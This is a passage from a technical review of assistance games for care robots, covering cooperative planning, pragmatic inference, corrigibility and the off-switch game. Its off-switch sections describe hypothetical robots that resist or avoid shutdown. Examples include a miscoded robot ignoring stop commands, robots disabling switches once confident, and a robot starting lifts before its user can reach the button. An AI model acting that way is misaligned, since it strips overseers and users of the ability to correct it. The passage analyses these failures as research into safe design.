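Malik and colleagues removed the rules from the search. Planners usually work backwards from the end of the game, using the Bellman update, which calculates the value of each action from the values already worked out for the next step. By the time a planner reaches a given step, it has already planned how the robot will respond to each action the person might take. It can therefore calculate the person's best action for each θ directly instead of trying every rule, which leaves only the robot's three actions to search. With three recipes, this cut the planning time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds.

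The new update also works for people who make mistakes, as long as the planner has a formula, such as the noisy-rational model, that turns the values of the person's options into choice probabilities. Later work, including *AssistanceZero* (2025, described in the section on simulated users), has solved larger games approximately.

All of these methods calculate the person's and the robot's policies together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the result is the best the pair could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ. A care recipient and a newly delivered robot have not made any such agreement.

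### Teaching instead of demonstrating

IRL assumes that people demonstrate a task as they would do it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not always the best way to inform a robot, even if the robot expects people to demonstrate that way. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple 1 − θ. The robot at first considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

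Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would learn only that θ is below 0.5. It would act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person gives up 0.02 points on their own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot interprets the choice accordingly.

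Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. In one example with two such areas, a person acting as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A person who was teaching visited both areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations, even though it used maximum-entropy IRL, which does not account for teaching.

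In these examples the robot learns first and then acts on its average estimate of θ. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares such a robot with one that learns while it acts. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), Shah and colleagues showed that a robot that learns while it acts can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does.

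The cooking game shows one reason for a robot to act while it is still learning. Suppose the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both need meat. The robot can prepare the meat right away and use the person's first move to find out which dish they want. A robot that had to finish learning before it acted would waste that turn. Similarly, a feeding robot could pick up the next piece of food while it is still unsure how fast to bring it to the mouth.

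### Reading actions as messages

If you hear that some of the guests have arrived, you assume others haven't, because a helpful speaker would have told you if they all had. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to robots. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what they will convey, and a pragmatic robot takes this into account when interpreting them. By contrast, a literal robot assumes the person is acting as if alone.

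Fisac and colleagues start from the noisy-rational model but change what it measures:

P(person's action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, robot's belief, both actions; θ))

Q is the total reward the pair can expect from this point on. Because Q depends on the robot's belief, an action can be valuable for what the robot learns from it. The robot uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to interpret the action. This is circular because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues look for a solution in which the values and interpretations are consistent, working backwards from the end of the game.

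In one example, a person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person does nothing. A pragmatic robot infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to confirm it. A literal robot that sees the same behaviour keeps making salad.

They also simulated a game with four recipes, in which the robot started with no idea which one the person wanted. These are the chances that the pair made the right dish:

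| Simulated person | Person acts as if alone, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses best | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the person's choices are very noisy, because the noise obscures what the person is trying to convey. This matters for users who have trouble controlling a joystick or a switch.

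Malik and colleagues found similar behaviour in the sandwich game. If the person wants soup, they prepare tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing, even though preparing bread would be more useful if they were alone. Doing nothing works as a signal only because the robot expects anyone who wants soup to prepare tomatoes. A real user might do nothing because they are tired, and the robot would conclude that they want a sandwich.

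An assistance game may also have more than one consistent solution. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The red button would naturally mean the red object, but the opposite code works equally well if the person and the robot both use it. If they use different codes, the robot brings the wrong object every time.

### A shortcut that ignores the value of asking

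Exact planning remains too slow for most real tasks, so designers use shortcuts. One of the most common is QMDP, which Fern and colleagues used in their assistant. For each possible goal, the robot works out how good an action would be if it knew that goal. It then averages these values using its present belief:

value of action = sum over goals of P(goal) × Q(action, if the goal is known)

This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. It is much faster than solving the full POMDP, but a robot planning this way has no reason to act to reduce its uncertainty.

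QMDP can fail in the feeding example from the first section, where asking first was worth 8 points out of a possible 10. Suppose the robot can also hold still for a moment, losing one point. Under QMDP, this option is worth 9, because the calculation treats the robot as knowing what to do from the next step on. If the user is waiting for the robot, holding still reveals nothing, so the robot repeats the calculation, holds still again, and may never ask or feed the user. Fern and colleagues note that their assistant would often do nothing when the goal was very unclear, and they suggest planning a few steps ahead when information is valuable.

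### A robot that the user cannot correct

In some games the QMDP assumption is true, because a single well-chosen action can tell the robot everything. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe such games using a block-building task. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and they have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one on top and one at the side. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point:

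| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if the person wants the wide shape | Reward if the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a prior probability b of only 0.25. Lazarski and Fisac analyse this case using four levels of reasoning, which they call H0, R1, H2 and R3.

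H0 is a person who acts as if alone. If they want the wide shape, they must place their block at the side. If they want the tall shape, both positions are equally good, so they choose each half the time.

R1 is a literal robot, which assumes that the person is H0. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives the wide shape a probability of

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.25, this is 0.4. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot's probability for the tall shape rises to 1, and it completes that shape by adding a block at the side. The person has no move that leads to the wide shape whenever b is below one third. Assuming that the person is more reliable doesn't help, because the formula already describes a person who never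 makes a mistake.

H2 is a pedagogic person, who predicts how R1 will respond. In this prediction R1 is slightly unreliable and follows the noisy-rational model itself. If its rationality parameter is 1, it responds to a side block with another side block 40 per cent of the time, and to a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. H2 can then work out the expected reward from each move:

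| What H2 wants | Expected reward from side | Expected reward from top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone acting alone who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer either position. But H2 prefers the top because R1 is then more likely to respond correctly. This leaves the side position as a clear signal for the wide shape.

R3 is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person is H2. If H2 always takes the better option, H2 places a block at the side only when the goal is the wide shape. When R3 sees a side block, it therefore raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.25 to 1 and adds the second side block. The same happens with any prior above zero.

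This argument depends on R1 sometimes making errors. If R1 always took its best action, the pair would end up with the tall shape whatever H2 did, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either move and R3 could learn nothing from H2's choice. The result also depends on how reliably the person chooses. By the same formulas, if H2 follows the noisy-rational model with β = 5, a side block raises R3's belief to 0.86. With β = 1, the belief reaches only 0.40, no better than the literal robot's, and the robot again builds the wrong shape.

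Lazarski and Fisac proved that H2 and R3 are an optimal pair in every game that meets two conditions. First, none of H2's best actions for one goal can also be a best action for another, so that each goal has at least one signal of its own. Second, the pair must be able to signal the goal and still earn as much reward as if the robot had known it from the start. The proof applies in the limit where both players choose perfectly. It also requires a known list of goals that includes the true one, and a prior that both players know.

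The paperclip game fails both conditions. The person has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and someone with θ at 0.49 gives up a little reward to send the better signal. In games that meet both conditions, an algorithm can find the solution about as quickly as if the robot already knew the goal, and the algorithm can check the conditions first. Lazarski and Fisac call the resulting robot corrigible because the person can always redirect it. Whether a robot would let someone switch it off is a separate question, which the next section covers.

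### Working out a code over many rounds

The block builder had two signals for two goals. Someone who controls a robot with two switches may have many more preferences than signals, and the robot may not know in advance what each switch means. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how the person and the robot could work this out by playing a game repeatedly. In each round, the person has a preference, which may have changed since the previous round, and chooses an action. The robot sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1.

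They measure success by assistance regret:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward received)

In a fixed pair of policies, the person always uses the same action for the same preference, and the robot always responds to that action in the same way. The best fixed pair in hindsight is the one that would have earned the most reward over the whole sequence of preferences. The players try to match a fraction α of that reward.

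Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed a learning algorithm for each player and proved that, with α at 1 − 1/e, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the long run, the average reward is therefore at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed code would have earned. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on how a sequence of the person's actions can specify a new policy for the robot.

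A guarantee of 63 per cent is useful because choosing the best code can be extremely hard. Suppose a person with two switches has six needs, and the robot has three routines. Routine A meets needs 1, 2, 4 and 5, routine B meets 1, 2 and 3, and routine C meets 4, 5 and 6. A is the most useful single routine, but adding either of the others covers only five needs, whereas B and C together cover all six. The robot can check every pair when there are only three routines, but the number of combinations becomes enormous with many switches and routines.

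Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that a fast algorithm with a better guarantee for every assistance game would also beat 63 per cent on maximum coverage, which most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and a feeding robot with a few signals and routines could try all the combinations.

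The assumptions are a bigger obstacle for assistive robots. The robot's algorithm is fairly simple. For each of the person's actions, it keeps a separate record of which responses have worked well, and it adapts when these change. But the person also has to follow an algorithm, recalculating a plan from all their past preferences and changing it only occasionally so that the robot can keep up. Few diners would do this. The robot also has to see the reward in every round, so a user might have to rate every bite.

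The guarantee also requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so preferences can change from round to round but not in response to what the robot does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that without this restriction the players can keep losing reward indefinitely. For example, a game might have three preferences and two signals, and the players might earn one point whenever the robot's response matches the preference. In every round, the robot will get at least one preference right no more than half the time. An opponent who knows how the players have behaved can always choose that preference. The players then average at most half a point per round, while the best fixed code in hindsight would have averaged at least two thirds.

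Half a point is still more than 63 per cent of two thirds, but with five preferences and four signals the same argument rules out even the 63 per cent guarantee. A care recipient isn't trying to make the robot fail, so real losses may be much smaller. But their preferences could easily change in response to the robot. For example, someone who has just been startled by a fast approach may want the next one to be slow.

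### If people do not teach

A pragmatic robot can misread someone who isn't trying to teach it. In Malik and colleagues' simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the person was trying to teach the robot. When the person acted as if alone, the success rate fell to about 70 per cent if they chose perfectly and about 40 per cent if they chose noisily.

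In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption is safer for a robot that doesn't know whether the person is teaching. They imagine a robot learning whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, someone acting as if alone may take either the grass or the pavement, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, will therefore be too quick to conclude that grass is forbidden when it sees someone on the pavement.

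Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs always come in this order, with ties allowed:

1. pedagogic person and pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic person and literal robot
3. literal person and literal robot
4. literal person and pragmatic robot

Here a literal person is one who acts as if alone. The proof ranks the four pairs of person and robot in three steps. First, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot's policy is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. Second, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Third, a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to a literal person. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is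 teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is not.

The block game shows how much this can matter. Suppose a quarter of users want the wide shape, as the robot's prior implies, and everyone follows their policy without mistakes. The average rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.50 | 2.00 |

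The pragmatic robot loses a quarter of a point with people who don't teach and gains half a point with people who do, so in this example it is the better choice if more than a third of users teach. The theorem shows which mistake is worse, but a designer also needs to know how common each kind of user is. Milli and Dragan compared the two robots on data from 60 people (covered in the section on how people really choose) and found that the literal robot did at least as well even when people were trying to teach.

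Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block game, anyone who learns what the two positions mean to the pragmatic robot can get either shape, but a person who wants the wide shape can never get it from the literal robot. This argument is good when someone uses the robot every day, since they have time to learn how it interprets their actions. It is weaker for a first meal, or for someone whose tremor sometimes puts the block in the wrong place.

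A robot could instead try to learn how each person behaves. Fern and colleagues' assistant began with the noisy-rational model, counted its predictions as a small number of observed actions, and then added the user's real actions. This let it learn habits such as always taking the same route, but only because each trial ended with the user picking up an object, which revealed their goal. A feeding robot never observes θ, so it can't check its interpretation in the same way, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling preferences from mistakes remains.

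## Theory: when doubt makes a robot accept correction

If a robot has misread someone, that person may need to stop it. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot that is unsure what the person wants can have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

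### The value of waiting

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore earns whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose using its average estimate, which gives it max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0 either:

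E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that the action could be good and could be bad.

Suppose a robot lifts a woman from her bed into a wheelchair each morning. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she wants to be moved. The lift is worth 10 points if she does, and −20 if she doesn't because her hip hurts. (These points are invented, like those for the feeding robot.) Lifting her at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, and doing nothing is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops the lifts that would hurt.

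This works only if her decision depends on what she wants. If the switch went off at random, a robot that waited would sometimes lift and sometimes do nothing, which on average could never beat the better of the two. The robot also has to be uncertain about U. If it knew U, it would gain nothing by waiting and would lose whenever she made a mistake.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, builds a general proposal on this result in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about them and learn from what people do. In an example from the book, retold in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 points to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at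 once is worth 10 points on average. If the assistant asks first, the user agrees six times in ten, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average. The assistant needs no separate rule about obedience, because asking is the best way to pursue its objective.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot earned the most reward when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't just make a robot as doubtful as possible.

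### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the woman gives the wrong answer a fraction ε of the time, whether or not she wants to be moved. Waiting is then worth

8 × (1 − ε) − 4 × ε = 8 − 12ε

This falls to 4, the value of lifting her at once, when ε is one third. The threshold depends on how sure the robot is:

| Robot's probability that she wants to be moved | Value of lifting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Waiting pays if her error rate is below |
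|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the top row, the robot's alternative to waiting is to do nothing. At 67 per cent, lifting and doing nothing have the same expected value, so the robot should wait for any answer more reliable than a coin toss. At 99 per cent, it should wait only for someone who almost never errs. These figures also assume that waiting loses no points. If the interruption takes off even half a point, the robot should not wait at all at 99 per cent.

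Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (sensitivity of the person's decision to U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrides the robot)

Sensitivity here means the average increase in the probability that the person allows the action for each extra point of U. The paper applies this measure to the noisy-rational model, which assumes that people seldom make mistakes when a lot is at stake. That assumption may not hold for someone with a tremor, whose hand could slip just as often when the stakes are high.

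Their example of an unreliable person is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, which should not offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. But a robot that sees only button presses can't easily tell poor judgement from an unsteady hand. In the formula, both make the person's decision less sensitive to U, so the robot has less reason to wait for someone who has trouble using a switch.

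Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make asking worse than acting. If the hotel booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 points, booking at once is worth 40 points on average and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant should therefore book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Speech recognition could easily make errors more often than that, and people sometimes misreport what they want.

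Neth also separates listening to someone from deferring to them. An ideal Bayesian robot never expects to do worse by hearing a free answer, but it may still act against that answer. Suppose the lifting robot is 99 per cent sure that the woman wants to be moved and thinks she answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time. If she says no, its confidence falls only to 84 per cent. It still calculates that lifting her is worth about 5 points, so it lifts her.

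Whether a robot is willing to listen at all depends on its design. Neth points out that a robot that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a robot that might update wrongly can sometimes do better by not listening.

### As the robot grows confident

The table also shows that the robot's incentive to defer fades as it learns. The gain from waiting is four points when the robot is 80 per cent sure, but only 0.2 points when it is 99 per cent sure. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, raised this objection in response to Russell's group, according to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Once a robot has learned everything it can from a person, it has no further use for their corrections. A robot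 that foresees this may also have a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of other sources as a further condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated doubt and a sufficiently rational person.

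Defenders of Russell's approach reply that justified confidence is harmless. If the robot is 99 per cent sure and is right 99 times in 100, it loses little by not waiting. This is a good reply if the robot's learning leads to the truth, but it may not. The results on identifiability show that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data, and a poor prior or a wrong model of the person can make the robot confident in the wrong one. Less extreme confidence can also do harm. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, the literal robot could not be corrected once it gave the wrong shape a probability above two thirds.

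A robot that helps with physical care has another reason to keep waiting. However well it knows the woman's general preferences, it can't feel whether her hip hurts this morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch is useful even to a robot that knows someone's reward function exactly, because the person may know a crucial fact that the robot doesn't. If the robot's model allows for such facts, it should always keep some doubt about today's lift.

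Sometimes the robot is the one with the extra information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
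|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the user's average rises to 1.75. The user makes no mistakes here but can't see that the older code is fairly harmless.

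Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant could always defer without loss if it could tell the user everything it had observed. But they found that limited communication can make it defer less. A lifting robot that detects a loose strap should therefore tell the woman before asking for her decision.

### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the designers make a programming error. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 points or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. A safe action is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it expects at least 2 points either way. This loses 50 points in 5 per cent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. The other games can't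 make up for this, since none is worth more than 2.

Adding a shutdown command makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, as Russell recommends, but every preference it considers possible favours carrying on, so it ignores the command. If the designers instead program the robot to always stop on command, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9 points.

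The remedy fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the command works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut down unnecessarily. A reward that exactly offsets the points the robot loses is fragile, because even a trivial advantage from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey concludes that a small, simple module should handle shutdown, so that engineers can verify it and it works even when the rest of the program is wrong.

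Obeying every order can also serve a person poorly. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot that can choose whether to follow them (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017). They proved that if the robot's model is right, acting on the preferences it infers works at least as well on average as obeying, and works better whenever the person's mistakes lead the robot to disobey. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain over obeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

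This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose speed is the only feature in the lifting robot's reward function. The fastest lift is best if the weight on speed is positive, and the slowest is best if it is negative, so no weight makes a medium speed better than both. If the woman orders a medium speed because it hurts her hip least, the robot will treat the order as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

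Milli and colleagues also found advantages in using the single θ that best fits the orders. A robot that does this obeys the first order it receives whenever any other robot that infers θ would. A wrong β can mislead a robot that uses its whole belief, but it doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the best-fitting θ, because it rescales all the estimated weights equally.

They used this to design a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to the action the person ordered. If it often would not have, the robot's model probably lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. (The section on joystick input and physical corrections covers robots that notice such problems during a task.) Carey points out that the test can miss other errors. If the robot's program confuses two actions, the robot may appear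 to predict every order perfectly and then always carry out the worse action.

### A stop button for a robot that lifts people

A robot in physical contact with its user needs a stop button that works whatever the robot has inferred. The robot in the earlier example is 99 per cent sure the woman wants to be moved, and she presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time. If its belief is accurate, always obeying her is worth 9.4 points per lift and always lifting her is worth 9.7, so obeying her loses 0.3 points. But if she actually wants to stay in bed one morning in five, obeying her is worth 7.4 points and always lifting her only 4. Obeying her is therefore the better policy if the chance that the robot is wrong in this way is more than about one in 12.

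The case for obeying is stronger if an unwanted lift could injure her. If such a lift subtracts 200 points instead of 20, obeying is worth 9.3 points and always lifting is worth 7.9, even if the robot's belief is accurate. Designers have to compare the two in advance, because a robot with a faulty model may do so incorrectly.

They also have to decide what stopping means. In the off-switch game, switching off is always worth zero, but cutting the power halfway through a lift could drop the woman or leave her hanging. A safer stop might hold her still until she chooses to go up or down. The robot can be less obedient about starting than about stopping. It can question an order to lift if a strap is loose, since a short delay usually does little harm.

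Inference is still useful after she presses the button. If she often presses it by accident, the robot can make resuming easier, but it should not learn to ignore her. If its reward depends on finishing lifts, the robot could also learn to get around the button, for example by starting a lift before she can reach it. The fixed safety system should therefore also include the rule that the robot may not move her until she can reach the button.

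## Theory: preferences that are still forming or can be changed

Most of the methods described so far treat a person's preferences as fixed, so the robot only has to find them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, but not in response to the robot. Real preferences can change for at least three reasons. Someone who has never used a feeding robot may still be finding out what they like. Over a year of using one, they may gradually come to want something different. And a robot that always does things one way may change what its user wants.

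These cases can overlap. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak. A newcomer's early choices and the options the robot offers could therefore shape the preferences it is trying to learn.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a person who learns their preferences by trying things. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a player chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards are unknown, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option in each round, and the robot delivers either that option or another one. The person sees what the robot delivered and experiences the reward. The robot never observes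 the reward, so it has to learn from the requests alone. The pair tries to minimise regret:

regret = sum over rounds of (average reward of the best option − average reward of the option delivered)

If the person already knew what they liked and asked for the best option more often than any other, the robot's task would be easy. It could deliver whichever option the person had requested most often, and its expected total number of mistakes would stay below a fixed limit, however long the interaction lasted.

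The same rule can fail when the person is still learning what he prefers. Suppose a man knows that a spoon suits him for 60 per cent of bites. A fork would suit him for 80 per cent, but he has never tried it. He asks for the fork once and it goes badly, as it will one time in five. His record with the fork is now zero out of one, so he returns to the spoon. The robot soon settles on the spoon too, and he never discovers that the fork is better.

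Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can avoid this trap if the person asks most often for whichever option has the best average so far. The robot keeps trying every option, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise delivers the most-requested one. The man's average for the fork then rises towards 80 per cent, and he starts asking for it. In the long run, the average regret per round falls to zero. However, this guarantee does not cover the first few meals, and whenever the robot tries an option, it may give him a bite he didn't want.

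People who learn well alone are not always the easiest for a robot to help. Consider someone who repeats their last choice if it went well and switches at random if it went badly, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. Alone, this person never settles on the best option, because even that option sometimes fails and they then switch. But a robot that knows the strategy can work out every reward. If the person's next request matches what the robot just delivered, that option went well, and if not, it went badly. The robot can then use these rewards as well as the best possible learner would. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, with four options and 50 rounds, the person and robot together had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy they tested without a robot.

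By contrast, someone using Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given their experience so far. This strategy eventually settles on the best option, but its choices are partly random, so a switch may be due to a bad last bite or only to chance. The robot's help added only 0.6 points over 50 rounds, compared with 3.75 for someone using win-stay, lose-shift. Some of this gap arises because a person using Thompson sampling learns better alone and so has less to gain from help. But across 12 simulated strategies, the robot and person together did better when the person's early requests revealed more about the best option.

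Chan and colleagues also proved a minimum for how much the requests must reveal. For a robot to choose wrongly no more than a fraction f of the time among N equally likely options, they must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits

of information about which option is best. With eight options and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 1.7 bits. Someone who controls the robot with a yes-or-no switch conveys at most one bit per answer, so they would have to answer at least twice, and probably many more times if they were still learning.

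A robot can do harm if it ignores the fact that a person is still learning what they prefer. When the simulated robot assumed that the person already knew their preferences, the pair did worse than the person alone for four of the five learning strategies. It was safer to assume that the person usually picks the option that has worked best so far and occasionally picks at random. This improved the results for every strategy except one that was already close to optimal. But the simulated people were programs that followed simple rules, and their rewards never depended on the situation. A real diner might switch from a fork to a spoon because the next course is soup, and the robot would wrongly infer that the fork had worked badly.

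*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what a robot can infer by only watching a person who is still learning what they like. One of the two kinds of learner it considers is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. The robot knows nothing else about how they choose. To find such a person's favourite option, the robot can copy their latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total shortfall is then at most one point more than theirs. However, no method lets the robot reliably work out how much they like the other options. Someone who always asks for soup might dislike everything else or might like every dish equally, so if the soup ran out, the robot would not know whether another dish would do.

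The other kind of learner follows the noisy-rational model, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. The robot can infer from their less favoured choices how much they like each option. If the man eventually asks for the fork 80 per cent of the time and the spoon 20 per cent, then with β = 1 the fork must be worth ln 4 (about 1.4) points more than the spoon. The paper proves that a robot can use overall frequencies in this way and that its average error shrinks to zero, because early experiments make up a shrinking share of the choices. However, the robot has to know β, and the guarantee becomes weak if the person rarely chooses some options.

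### Keeping up with tastes that drift

Counting every choice equally works only if the person eventually settles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system closely tied to its users' past preferences becomes steadily more misaligned as circumstances change. A simple remedy is to assume a small chance h that the person's preference has changed since the last bite. With two hypotheses, "wants it slow" and "wants it fast", the robot adjusts its belief in "slow" before each new click:

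adjusted belief = (1 − h) × old belief + h × (1 − old belief)

It then applies Bayes' rule as before. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and assumes β = 1, so that people click the button they want 73 per cent of the time. The user clicks "slower" at 20 bites in a row. If h is zero, each click multiplies the odds in favour of "slower" by e, and they reach almost 500 million to one. If the user then comes to want a fast approach, the robot would return to even odds only after 20 more clicks on "faster" than on "slower". Since the user would still click the wrong button 27 per cent of the time, this would take about 43 bites on average.

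Even a small h makes the robot much quicker to respond:

| Assumed chance of change per bite | Belief in "slow" after 20 "slower" clicks | Belief after one "faster" click | "Faster" clicks in a row until "fast" is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 21 |
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 4 |
| 5% | 97% | 82% | 3 |
| 20% | 88% | just under 50% | 1 |

The adjustment moves the belief towards even odds before each bite, so old evidence gradually counts for less. The drawback is that the robot can never become fully certain. In the feeding example from the first section, a robot that can't ask should approach fast only if the probability of "wants it slow" is below one in six. If h is 20 per cent, that probability is never below 27 per cent at the start of a bite, even for someone who has clicked "faster" every time, so the robot would always approach this person too slowly. If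 h is 5 per cent, the probability falls to 8 per cent, which is low enough.

The robot also has to distinguish a change in preferences from a series of mistakes. If a user's tremor gets worse in the evening, their clicks become more random, and a robot that assumes a constant β may conclude that their preferences keep changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses this problem for moral judgements. It suggests weighting old and new data differently when a preference has really changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers are merely unstable. It also argues that designers need to understand why a preference changed, because they should sometimes ignore the change.

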